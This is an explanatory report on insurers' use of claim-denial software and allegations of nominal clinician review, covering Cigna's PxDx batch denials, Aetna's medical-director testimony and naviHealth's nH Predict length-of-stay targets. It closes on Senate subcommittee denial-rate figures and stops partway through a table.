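# Rubber-Stamp Review of Algorithmic Denials in Health Insurance and Benefits Claims

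## How a claim is denied and who must sign the denial

Health insurers and public benefit agencies in the United States use software to sort claims, and some of it marks claims for denial. Before an insurer sends a denial on medical grounds, a doctor or another clinician often has to approve it. Since 2023, journalists, patients who sued and government investigators have described people signing denials without anyone judging the case. Insurers dispute this. The states and health plans interviewed for *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, emphasized that their tools do not deny requests and that a human reviews every denial.

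Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, wrote about algorithms that go wrong when people do not provide "the expected bulwark against error" (Mello (2024), in *Denial*). A patient whose claim is denied receives the same signed letter whether the review was individual or nominal. In an individual review, the reviewer examines the facts of the patient's case and could decide either way. In a nominal review, commonly called rubber-stamping, the reviewer approves the denial without examining the case.

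The courts have not decided which of the two happened in the best-known disputes. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that class actions over the use of algorithms in denials were still moving through the courts in May 2026. Much of the public account therefore comes from internal documents, former employees, allegations in lawsuits and the companies' replies.

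### One claim from submission to external review

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, took a small claim through every stage. ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, reported his case in a March 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum. In the autumn of 2021, his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a blood test confirmed it. The $350 bill for the test went to Cigna, the insurer that managed his company's health plan.

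A medical bill reaches an insurer largely as codes for the patient's diagnosis and the procedure. Software checks the codes first. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that a nurse usually screens the claim next, followed by a medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide whether it will cover care. Taking one denial through these steps can cost a few hundred dollars, they said, so Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to contest the bills.

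ProPublica reported that van Terheyden's claim went through PxDx, Cigna's "procedure-to-diagnosis" system, which matches billed procedures to accepted diagnosis codes, and that a medical director signed the denial. Former employees said directors signed such denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called that description incorrect.

The letter told van Terheyden that the test was not "medically necessary". For health plans in private employment, the Department of Labor says a denial notice must give the specific reasons, any plan provision behind them, and any guideline the plan relied on or an offer to supply it free. A denial on medical grounds must also explain the clinical judgment as it applies to the patient's circumstances, or offer to explain it, which presupposes that somebody made such a judgment.

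The member then has at least 180 days to file an internal appeal, in which the plan reviews its own decision. Under the Department's rules, the new reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer must give the first decision no weight and must consult a qualified medical professional if the case involves medical judgment. A different Cigna doctor reviewed van Terheyden's appeal and upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a patient would ordinarily need a test to have such a record.

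His plan also allowed an external review, independent of the insurer. In late June 2022, seven months after the test, a doctor working for the review company MCMC read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. If appeal rates are similar for other kinds of coverage, whoever signs the first denial is nearly always the last person at the insurer to consider the claim.

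### Before, during and after treatment

Van Terheyden already had his test result when Cigna refused to pay for the test. This was a post-service review, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care already given. Most claims in employer health plans are of this type, and the Department of Labor gives plans 30 days to decide them, with a possible extension. In its defence, Cigna told ProPublica that these reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after the service, but a denial can still leave the patient with the bill.

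Prior authorization comes before treatment. The doctor's office sends clinical information, and the insurer approves the request, asks for more documents, approves less than the doctor wanted, or refuses. Employer plans have 15 days to decide, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. A refusal can mean that the patient never gets the treatment. Prior authorization is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits. KFF counted nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization.

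In concurrent review, insurers decide during a patient's care how much longer they will pay for it. This most affects post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, whether in a nursing facility, in a rehabilitation or long-term hospital, or at home. A denial sets the date when the insurer will stop paying. The patient, often still in the facility, must leave, pay from that day on, or appeal quickly. The dispute over UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth concerns these end dates and the part played in them by nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay.

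The sums are also much larger. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023 and $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital, according to figures that KFF quotes from Medicare's payment advisers. A proper review of a $350 blood test may cost the insurer as much as the claim, but reviewing a nursing stay costs little compared with the stay itself, and the insurer's spending depends on how many days it pays for.

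### Why a medical denial needs a clinician

Medical necessity is the plan's test of whether a treatment suits the patient's condition well enough to be covered, so two people who ask for the same scan can get different answers. Many denials don't involve medical necessity. An insurer may refuse because the plan excludes the service, the provider is outside its network or the form is incomplete. MACPAC notes that people in the field often call these administrative denials. A clerk or a program can decide them from the plan document and the membership file. One state told MACPAC that its system issues administrative denials automatically and directs the provider to resubmit.

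A denial for lack of medical necessity overrides the opinion of the doctor who saw the patient, which is the reason for requiring a clinician on the insurer's side to review it. Many states require a company doctor to do this. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review coverage policies and apply their expertise. In Medicare Advantage, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations* requires a physician or other suitable health professional to review a medical denial before the plan issues it. MACPAC found that federal Medicaid rules require someone with appropriate expertise to make denial decisions in managed care plans, but contain no equivalent requirement for the part of Medicaid in which the state pays providers directly.

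Insurers attributed only 5% of in-network marketplace denials in 2024 to lack of medical necessity, according to KFF, and 25% to administrative reasons. The largest category, at 36%, was "Other", with no reason listed, so the true share of medical denials could be much higher.

It can also be unclear which label applies. When a diagnosis code does not fit the procedure code, the mismatch may be a typing error, or it may reflect a view that patients with that diagnosis do not need the procedure. ProPublica pointed out that Medicare and Medicaid have an automatic check that stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds. PxDx also compared codes, but the letter to van Terheyden gave a medical reason. If Cigna had treated the mismatch as a coding error, the case for requiring a doctor's signature would have been much weaker.

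### Fixed rules and statistical predictions

PxDx is a list, according to published descriptions, though news coverage tends to call all of this software AI. Tools of its type apply fixed rules of the form "if the bill is for this test and the diagnosis is not among those accepted for it, mark the claim". Insurers have used such rules for many years, and states and plans reported them to MACPAC more often than any other kind of automation.

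A statistical model finds patterns in data on many earlier patients and uses them to forecast an outcome for a new one, such as the number of days in a nursing facility. nH Predict is one such model. Insurers already commonly use newer tools. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that, in a 2024 survey of large health insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

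Fixed rules and predictive models fail differently. A fixed rule cannot account for anything outside the codes, and a mistake in it repeats in every claim it touches. A patients' advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm led to denials for large numbers of people. But a reviewer who opens the file can see which condition the claim failed and check whether the record meets it. A prediction gives the reviewer no such condition to check. It can be accurate across a thousand patients and wrong about the one in question, and Mello and colleagues observe that predictive models reveal little about what drives a particular result. To disagree, the reviewer has to form an independent estimate of the patient's needs, which takes longer and is harder to defend to a supervisor. Models that learn from an insurer's past decisions can also repeat its wrongful denials because they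 treat those denials as correct.

Fixed rules are not the safer choice in every case. In *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) wrote that rules are probably more than adequate for simple decisions, such as approving low-cost tests with clear indications, but poorly suited to illnesses in which the trend over time matters. They proposed training models on the judgments of expert panels that include patient representatives, with human oversight and a right of appeal. They did not report a trial of such a system.

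### Which law applies

Who must sign a denial depends on who bears the cost of the coverage. In state-regulated insurance, the insurer sells coverage at its own risk, and state insurance law governs how it reviews claims. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays the claims and an insurer only administers them. These plans fall under ERISA, the federal law that governs most employer health plans and limits what members can sue for. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal Medicare rules and have their own appeals process. Under the 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, appeals go from the plan to an independent reviewer, then to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and the courts.

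One insurer may work in all three settings and have different duties in each. ERISA generally exempts self-funded plans from state insurance law, so a state law that requires human review of denials may not help their members. Most workers with coverage through an employer are in such plans, according to KFF. They are covered by a federal claims regulation instead. The ERISA Advisory Council's *2024 ERISA claims and appeals procedures* (2025) describes it as minimum procedural standards meant to secure a "full and fair review" of denied claims by fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in the members' interest. The Department of Labor's guide for members places the duty to consult a medical professional at the appeal stage, which few patients reach. According to KFF, federal regulators have not yet interpreted what "full and fair" means when an AI tool is used in the decision.

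### How a review becomes nominal

"Rubber-stamping" covers at least three different failures, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

The main complaint about Cigna's PxDx system is that the reviewer may sign a denial without seeing the patient's file. When a reporter described the system to the Maryland Insurance Administration, the regulator answered that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software", they would find it difficult to comply with the state's requirement of objective and flexible evaluation. This answer was conditional, and the regulator made no finding against Cigna. An insurer's computer records should, however, show whether anyone opened the patient's file before signing.

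Lack of time is harder to establish. A reviewer may have the full record on screen but too many cases to do more than glance at it. Mello and colleagues write that insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical expertise and work under extreme time pressure, and they fear this leaves staff poorly placed to spot errors in an AI tool's output. The time a review needs depends on the case. A missing diagnosis code takes moments to confirm, while the record of an elderly patient recovering from a stroke may run to hundreds of pages, so an average time per case is hard to interpret without knowing what the cases were.

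A reviewer may also have both the file and the time, reach a different view from the software, and be penalized for acting on that view. Mello and colleagues report a worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs, and naviHealth is accused of holding staff to the predicted length of stay. Such a review can look thorough on paper, because the reviewer opened the record and wrote notes. Evidence of the pressure would have to come from performance targets, what happened to employees who missed them, and how often reviewers departed from the tool's output.

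Software can influence a decision even when the human review is more than nominal. If it assembles and summarizes the evidence, the summary may give a conscientious reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, a risk that both Mello and colleagues and MACPAC raise. The reviewer remains free to decide either way, but starts from the software's version of the case. Mello and colleagues would have insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary of the file, though they accept that this would save less time.

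## The critics' case on Cigna: denials signed in batches

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed for their March 2023 investigation. Critics argue that nobody can judge in about a second whether a patient needed a test, so the doctors who signed those denials were not making medical decisions. Former Cigna doctors also described how they worked, and the man who designed the system openly discussed and defended it.

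### From the list to the signature

PxDx rejects claims using a list that pairs tests and procedures with the conditions for which Cigna will cover them. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who became an insurance executive, drew up the list with his team at Cigna. Former employees said it concentrates on services that typically cost a few hundred dollars.

When a bill for a listed service arrives, the software compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the list includes that pair, Cigna says, the system approves the claim automatically. Otherwise the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director. Two former Cigna doctors said these claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A director who doubted the result would have had to open the patient's file to learn more.

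According to the former employees, medical directors signed the denials electronically, in batches, without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former doctor told ProPublica, and said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Muney, speaking on the record, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims. The patient then received a letter in the director's name refusing payment on the grounds that the service was not medically necessary. Cigna disputes this account and describes PxDx on its website as a simple process that has sped up payments to physicians.

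One internal presentation is hard to reconcile with that description. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. The test can help establish whether diabetes or an autoimmune disease has damaged a patient's nerves. Officials estimated that the change would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, while still paying for the test for certain conditions. Cigna added the test. It had been paying every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file, so the change cannot have sped up payment by removing a review.

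Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same point about the whole system: "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't." But he did not help develop PxDx, and the presentation concerns a single test.

Muney defended the denials, saying that Cigna meant PxDx to stop payment for care it considered unnecessary or even harmful, and that it had a right to refuse these claims. He may be right about most of them, but the list cannot account for a patient's unusual history, and a director who only signs the denials will not notice that history.

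### Why directors did not open the files

Cigna recruited Muney in 2010 to look for savings. He was then managing health insurance for companies owned by the private equity firm Blackstone. PxDx let Cigna refuse some of the low-cost claims it had previously paid, and made each refusal cheaper because directors no longer had to open a file.

Muney told the reporters that reviewing every rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. By his account, speed was part of the design. If directors had begun opening files, Cigna would again have faced the expense that had led it to pay cheap claims. Giving doctors fewer cases would not by itself change a process that requires only their signature.

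A former Cigna official who helped conceive the process told ProPublica, on condition of anonymity, that he and his colleagues thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone". He said they sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. ProPublica cites no document recording that advice, and the official did not explain the lawyers' reasoning. The lawyers may have assumed that directors would examine the claims, or concluded that the law did not require them to.

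The legal department's papers could settle that point. In May 2023, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for every memorandum analysing the legality of PxDx, according to The Capitol Forum's *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System that Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* (2023). The committee also asked how many claims each medical director had denied, and how often patients appealed and won.

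Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, thought the reported speed alone justified an investigation. California's rules require insurers to give claims a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Jones told ProPublica that he found it hard to imagine a review of a few seconds meeting that standard. Patients have since taken the legal question to court.

### The counts and the 1.2 seconds

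Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of the cases they had handled, with a column headed "PxDx". According to ProPublica, Cheryl Dopke rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and Richard Capek rejected more than 80,000. Paul Rossi, a medical director at Cigna for over 30 years, denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year. None of them responded to the reporters. If these totals and the overall count cover the same two months, these three doctors signed most of the denials.

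The reporters relied on former Cigna doctors, who said that all the cases listed in the spreadsheet were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The doctors' account is plausible because Cigna says the system automatically approves correctly coded claims, which leaves little reason to send them to a doctor.

The 1.2-second figure is an average from internal spreadsheets that, as The Capitol Forum reported, tracked how fast the doctors worked. Nobody timed a director reading a claim, and the published articles do not explain when Cigna started and stopped timing. Batch signing also makes the time per claim somewhat artificial, because when a doctor signs 50 denials together, the average is the time for the batch divided by 50.

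A few claims may also have received a longer look than the average. If the figure is right, though, at most one in fifty can have had a full minute of a doctor's attention, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest.

Dopke's total leads to a similar conclusion without relying on measured review times. January and February 2022 had 41 weekdays. If she had spent eight hours of each one solely on PxDx claims, she would have had just under ten seconds per claim.

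Cigna allowed doctors far more time for other work. Its dashboards from early 2022 allotted four minutes for a prior authorization, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a physicians' organization that campaigns for national health insurance. At that rate, 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about sixty doctors working full time for the two months. Many claims for cheap tests would need less time, but even at one minute each, Cigna would have needed about fifteen doctors, which gives some idea of the staffing Muney wanted to avoid.

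The records do not show what share of claims Cigna denied through PxDx. Not every claim goes through the system, and the reporters could not determine how many of those that did were paid. The speed of signing is strong evidence about the quality of the review, but it can't show how many of the 300,000 patients should have had their bills paid.

### Van Terheyden's denial

Nick van Terheyden's claim for a $350 vitamin D test was among roughly 60,000 that Dopke denied in one month. His doctor had already recommended supplements by the time the first denial notice reached him in early 2022. Van Terheyden, who had worked in emergency care in the United Kingdom, found the letter vague and suspected that Dopke had not taken much care over his case. He called the denial "a clinical decision being second-guessed by someone with no knowledge of me".

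Cigna rejected van Terheyden's internal appeal in April. Another of its medical directors, Barry Brenner, signed the letter, which cited the lack of an earlier deficiency in the patient's records. An external reviewer overturned the denial in June and added that van Terheyden risked bone fractures without supplements.

Critics see this as the kind of mistake that a doctor who opened the file could have caught. The April decision makes that less certain, because Brenner's letter referred to what the records did not contain. That suggests someone at Cigna had looked at them, and Cigna still refused to pay. Reading the file did not help van Terheyden while the reviewer insisted on an earlier diagnosis. This is also a single case that reporters chose to tell, so it illustrates the process but does not show how often it goes wrong.

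### The testimony of an Aetna medical director

Five years before the Cigna investigation, CNN (2018) reported that Jay Ken Iinuma had testified under oath to making decisions at Aetna without reading patients' records. Iinuma was Aetna's medical director for Southern California from March 2012 to February 2015. He testified in October 2016, in a lawsuit by Gillen Washington, a young man with a serious immune deficiency.

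Washington depended on infusions of immunoglobulin, a blood product that helps the body resist infection. Aetna paid for them at first, but in 2014 it refused to authorize one in advance because it wanted current blood tests. CNN reported that Washington's doctor had told him more than once to come in for the tests and that he did not go for several months. He grew sicker without treatment and went into intensive care with a collapsed lung. His lawyer, Scott Glovsky, argued that he clearly needed the medication and that Aetna had broken its contract with him.

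Iinuma testified that nurses read the records and made recommendations to him, and that Aetna had trained him to work this way. CNN published parts of the exchange in *Aetna settles lawsuit at heart of California investigation* (2019). When Glovsky began a question by assuming that a director would have to review medical records, Iinuma interrupted to say that the nurse reviewed them and gave him the information he needed, such as laboratory values. Glovsky asked whether he ever looked at the records himself. "No, I did not," Iinuma replied, and he confirmed that this had been his practice throughout his time at Aetna. He also said he knew next to nothing about Washington's condition. He had a chance to amend the transcript the following month but left these answers unchanged.

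Iinuma's account changed after CNN broke the story in February 2018. Aetna released a new sworn statement in which he said he had understood "medical record" to mean a patient's entire history. He said he had generally reviewed the relevant portions that doctors submitted, along with the nurses' notes and Aetna's clinical policies. In a reply that PropertyCasualty360 (2018) published in full, Aetna called the reported excerpt a "gross misrepresentation" of its process. It added that it had paid for every treatment Washington had received since 2014 and that his failure to provide blood work had caused the only interruption.

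The two sworn accounts are difficult to reconcile. Iinuma might truthfully have denied reading complete histories if he had read only excerpts, but he had agreed that he relied on what the nurse prepared "instead of actually looking" at the records, and he had raised the nurse's role himself. Glovsky was not present to question him when he made the second statement. Aetna settled on undisclosed terms in late March 2019, before the trial, so no jury compared the two accounts. A spokesman for CVS Health, which by then owned Aetna, said that settlements were "by no means an admission of wrongdoing".

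The official inquiries did not publicly resolve the matter either. Jones, still California's insurance commissioner in 2018, announced an investigation in the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Commissioner Dave Jones issues statement confirming Aetna investigation* (2018). He said that denying coverage without a physician reviewing the records could violate the law. The state's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates most health plans in California, opened its own inquiry, according to KFF Health News' *California’s Regulators To Investigate Aetna’s Medical Coverage Decisions*. AJMC, a managed care journal, reported that Colorado, Washington and Connecticut soon followed. The California insurance department was still investigating in April 2019. Neither California regulator appears to have published a finding on whether Aetna's doctors read the records.

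The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Final Report Non-Routine Survey of Aetna Health of California Inc* (2019) covers a separate inspection. The regulator had scheduled it as a routine survey but reclassified it as non-routine because Aetna kept delivering documents late. None of the report's eleven deficiencies concerns doctors signing decisions without reading records. But inspectors examined 65 denials by medical groups that made decisions on Aetna's behalf, and in 42 of them the letter described the clinical criteria too vaguely for the patient to easily understand the basis of the decision.

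Iinuma's testimony is better evidence than an anonymous interview, because he gave it under oath and a lawyer could press him on it. But the practice he described was less extreme than Cigna's. At Aetna, a nurse had read the file and could point out anything unusual to the doctor. On Muney's account, no clinician at Cigna looked at a PxDx claim. Iinuma also described no software in the public parts of his testimony, so a doctor can sign without reading the records even where no algorithm has marked the claim.

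### Similar systems at other insurers

Muney told ProPublica that he had solved the problem of low-cost claims once before, as an executive at UnitedHealthcare, where he worked with a group that built a similar system so that doctors could quickly deny claims in bulk. UnitedHealthcare replied that its technology allowed "fast, efficient and streamlined coverage decisions" in line with members' benefits, clinical criteria and the law. It did not directly address whether it used a system like Cigna's. ProPublica published no internal UnitedHealthcare records to check Muney's account against, so the evidence for this earlier system is much weaker than the evidence on PxDx.

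Industry sources also told The Capitol Forum that other large insurers operate similar systems, but gave no figures. Two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations after the Cigna report. Mike Kreidler, then insurance commissioner of Washington state, feared that Cigna "might be the tip of the iceberg" and said he and other state regulators were searching their files for complaints that seemed to describe automatic denials. Complaints may be a poor guide to how common the practice is, because patients cannot tell from a signed letter whether the doctor opened their file. Even Van Terheyden, a physician, knew nothing about PxDx when his bill arrived.

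## The critics' case on UnitedHealth: stays held to a predicted length

Staff at UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth follow patients for days or weeks. Several told reporters in 2023 that the company had stopped paying for a patient's nursing facility stay in line with nH Predict's projection, even though they had judged that the patient needed longer. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who critics say denied claims without forming an opinion about them, naviHealth's clinicians by these accounts formed opinions but were not free to act on them.

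Most of the evidence comes from *Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), four investigations for the health news outlet STAT that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. Ross and Herman obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees, nearly all of them anonymous. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so.

Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, built naviHealth around an algorithm he acquired by buying a small company for $6 million. He wanted to shorten stays he thought wasteful, and he had reason to, because nursing homes had profited for decades by keeping patients as long as possible. UnitedHealth's Optum division acquired naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. Several former employees said that naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, had helped them understand what patients were likely to need.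 But they complained that under Optum, the predicted discharge date became a target.

### From the patient's details to the end of coverage

Ross and Herman described how a care coordinator, one of the naviHealth clinicians who follow patients through their stays, used nH Predict for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The coordinator entered his diagnoses and answered menu questions, such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could understand a newspaper and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes, nH Predict estimated a stay of 17 days.

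The tool estimates the length of stay by finding similar patients in a database of about six million. It compares diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation, and physical and mental function. Its six-page report also covers the hours of therapy and the help that the patient may need after leaving. Staff run the tool while the patient is in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. NaviHealth said the database drew on many years of reports from care providers, but would not say exactly whose records were in it. As of 2023, NaviHealth had published no study of how accurate the predictions were.

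The estimate describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that some patients leave nursing homes because their money or insurance runs out. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, warned that the neediest patients would suffer if the length of their stay were set by an average, and that nobody can know at admission how a patient's condition will change.

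UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, although it says their clinical judgment determines the final schedule. By that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only a medical director can deny care, after what the company describes as an individualized review that does not rely on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors for all its work.

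Both sides therefore agree that the prediction helps determine when someone considers ending coverage, but they disagree about whether it also determines the decision.

Two training documents suggest that managers expected the predictions to influence decisions. One told coordinators to discuss the predictions twice with patients and their clinicians. They were to raise the tentative discharge date on the first visit, so that a denial would not leave the patient "surprised", and to talk again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Coordinators could hardly schedule that second conversation without expecting a denial before the medical director had made one. The other document, which naviHealth updated soon after Optum bought the company, told coordinators how to respond when nurses objected that a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to reply that the projection already adjusted for severity,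 and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but even then the nursing home had to show why its patient should not follow the average.

The clearest written sign of a doctor using the prediction comes from an older case, that of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. In June 2019, nH Predict projected that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". UnitedHealth did not insure Walter and did not yet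 own naviHealth, so her records cannot show how medical directors decide cases in UnitedHealth's own plans.

In staff messages from 2021, when UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, coordinators complained that medical directors were cutting off patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics when nH Predict projected that they could go home. A supervisor responded to complaints about one doctor by saying the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, that doctor's reviews resembled those former employees described at Cigna, and the coordinators' work made no difference to the patient. A naviHealth manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained medical directors to read every document in a case.

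After a denial, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending and can file a fast appeal with an outside contractor that settles such disputes for Medicare. If the patient wins, the payments continue, but naviHealth can review the stay again. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, and that another denial almost always followed. NaviHealth said it might deny a stay again because an obstacle to going home had been removed, such as when the patient's home now had a wheelchair ramp, or because it disagreed with the contractor.

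### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022, naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected, according to confidential documents that Ross and Herman obtained. For 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%. The new target appeared in one coordinator's performance goals and in a presentation to a larger group of employees, which tracked their monthly results. The group met the target early in the year but exceeded the allowed margin in the summer.

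The target applied to the combined stays of a coordinator's patients. If nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One patient could stay five extra days if the others left a total of four days early. The 2023 document also counted short stays, in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention these. Short stays lower the total, so the change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks.

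However, 1% is a very small margin for one person's caseload. As a hypothetical example, suppose a coordinator handles 500 stays a year, each predicted to last 17 days, and the predictions are right on average. If actual stays have a standard deviation of ten days, chance alone would typically shift the coordinator's average by 10/√500, or about 0.45 days, which is 2.6% of the prediction. About one coordinator in three would then miss the target without treating patients any differently from the others. Any realistic spread in recovery times would cause the same difficulty.

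NaviHealth told the reporters that the target was based on company-wide data, where such chance differences would largely cancel out. It said supervisors looked into why a coordinator had missed the target, and did not judge anyone on that number alone or apply it to a single patient's care. But one former coordinator said nH Predict had become "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". Former coordinators said managers asked them what they could have done to get a patient out by the projected date, and that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target.

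Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, was the only one of these coordinators to give her name. She said her managers set her target at under 3%, and later under 1%. NaviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023, after putting her on a performance plan and giving her chances to improve. She said the reasons included the length-of-stay target and late paperwork, which she blamed on the number of patients she had to see each day. Her dismissal shows that missing the target counted against her, but not that it would have been enough on its own to get her fired.

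One of Lynch's cases also shows why it is hard to separate the prediction from Medicare's own rules. A 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not manage the stairs at home when his projected discharge date arrived. A manager told Lynch to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to climb and descend stairs while sitting. The director of rehabilitation answered that he was not going to do that. Yet Lynch said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so a medical director who had never seen the prediction might also have refused to extend it.

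Supervisors also tracked appeals. In 2023, one supervisor presented figures showing that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of the year. Lynch said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing and wanted to know if she was asking them why. NaviHealth said that such questions helped it find unresolved problems and that it did not try to intimidate patients.

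The documents about the targets concern coordinators, who cannot deny care, but a patient can get more days without a medical director's review only if a coordinator approves them. A coordinator close to the limit has a reason to refer the case to a medical director instead, or not to argue for an extension. Lynch and the other coordinators said medical directors refused most of the extensions they requested. The published documents do not show a length-of-stay target for medical directors. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the patients suing it its criteria for evaluating medical directors, but in February 2026 it was still resisting requests for employees' disciplinary records, which it called irrelevant and burdensome to produce.

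The patients' lawyers make a stronger claim than the former staff. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026) say that UnitedHealth does not permit employees to deviate from nH Predict and disciplines or dismisses those who do. That ban remains an allegation. The former coordinators described heavy pressure, but they could still ask for extensions and sometimes did.

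### Lokken and other patients

Gene Lokken's estate is the first-named plaintiff in that lawsuit, a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth ended coverage of Lokken's post-acute care after about 19 days, calling further care medically unnecessary although his own providers had found that he needed it. Other plaintiffs allege that coverage ended after about 14 days for Glennette Kell, 10 for Carol Clemens and 8 for Darlene Buckner. Frank Perry's four admissions allegedly ended in denials after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. A judge has dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims proceed.

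Riebel and colleagues call the patients' stories "remarkably similar" and attribute them to the systematic use of nH Predict. The lengths of the stays cannot confirm this, because one would expect them to vary whether the tool gave each patient a separate date or a doctor judged each case on its facts. To tell the two apart, the court would need to compare the date each patient's coverage ended with the date in that patient's nH Predict report.

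Ross and Herman obtained the records of Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member in Wisconsin who broke her leg in the summer of 2020. She entered a nursing home on August 3, after surgery, and her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, until about August 18. The notice ending payment came a couple of days later, when staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift.

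Millam's family appealed. Livanta, the outside contractor, agreed with UnitedHealthcare that she had no medical issues requiring daily skilled nursing. She stayed in the home until late October, when the bill had reached almost $40,000. On November 25, a judge ruled that she had still been a safety risk when payment stopped and that the insurer should pay in full. The timing closely fits the critics' account, but Livanta's decision complicates it because Livanta had no stake in the insurer's targets.

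NaviHealth did not hold Gary Bent, a patient in Connecticut, to the first discharge date it gave. His doctors expected him to need eight weeks of rehabilitation after brain surgery. His widow, Gloria, said naviHealth telephoned with a discharge date of July 4, 2022, before the nursing facility had evaluated him. The company dropped that date and issued its first denial on July 23, about six weeks into his recovery. Gloria Bent won two appeals and lost a third, which followed a few days after the second. Her husband came home with a fever, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth declined to comment on his care without a privacy waiver.

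### The Senate subcommittee's figures

Patients' stories cannot show whether denials became more common. In May 2023, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, for their records. Together they covered nearly 60% of people in such plans. The subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages, including meeting minutes, training materials and emails, and published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) described the report as part of a pattern of Democratic scrutiny of Medicare Advantage. The conclusions are those of one party's staff, but the denial rates came from the insurers' own data.

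The rates cover prior authorization requests for three kinds of facility: skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals.

| Insurer | Denials of post-acute requests, 2019–2022 | 2022 rate compared with the insurer's rate for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 8.7% in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021, 22.7% in 2022 | About 3 times as high |
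| CVS | Relatively stable | About 3 times as high |
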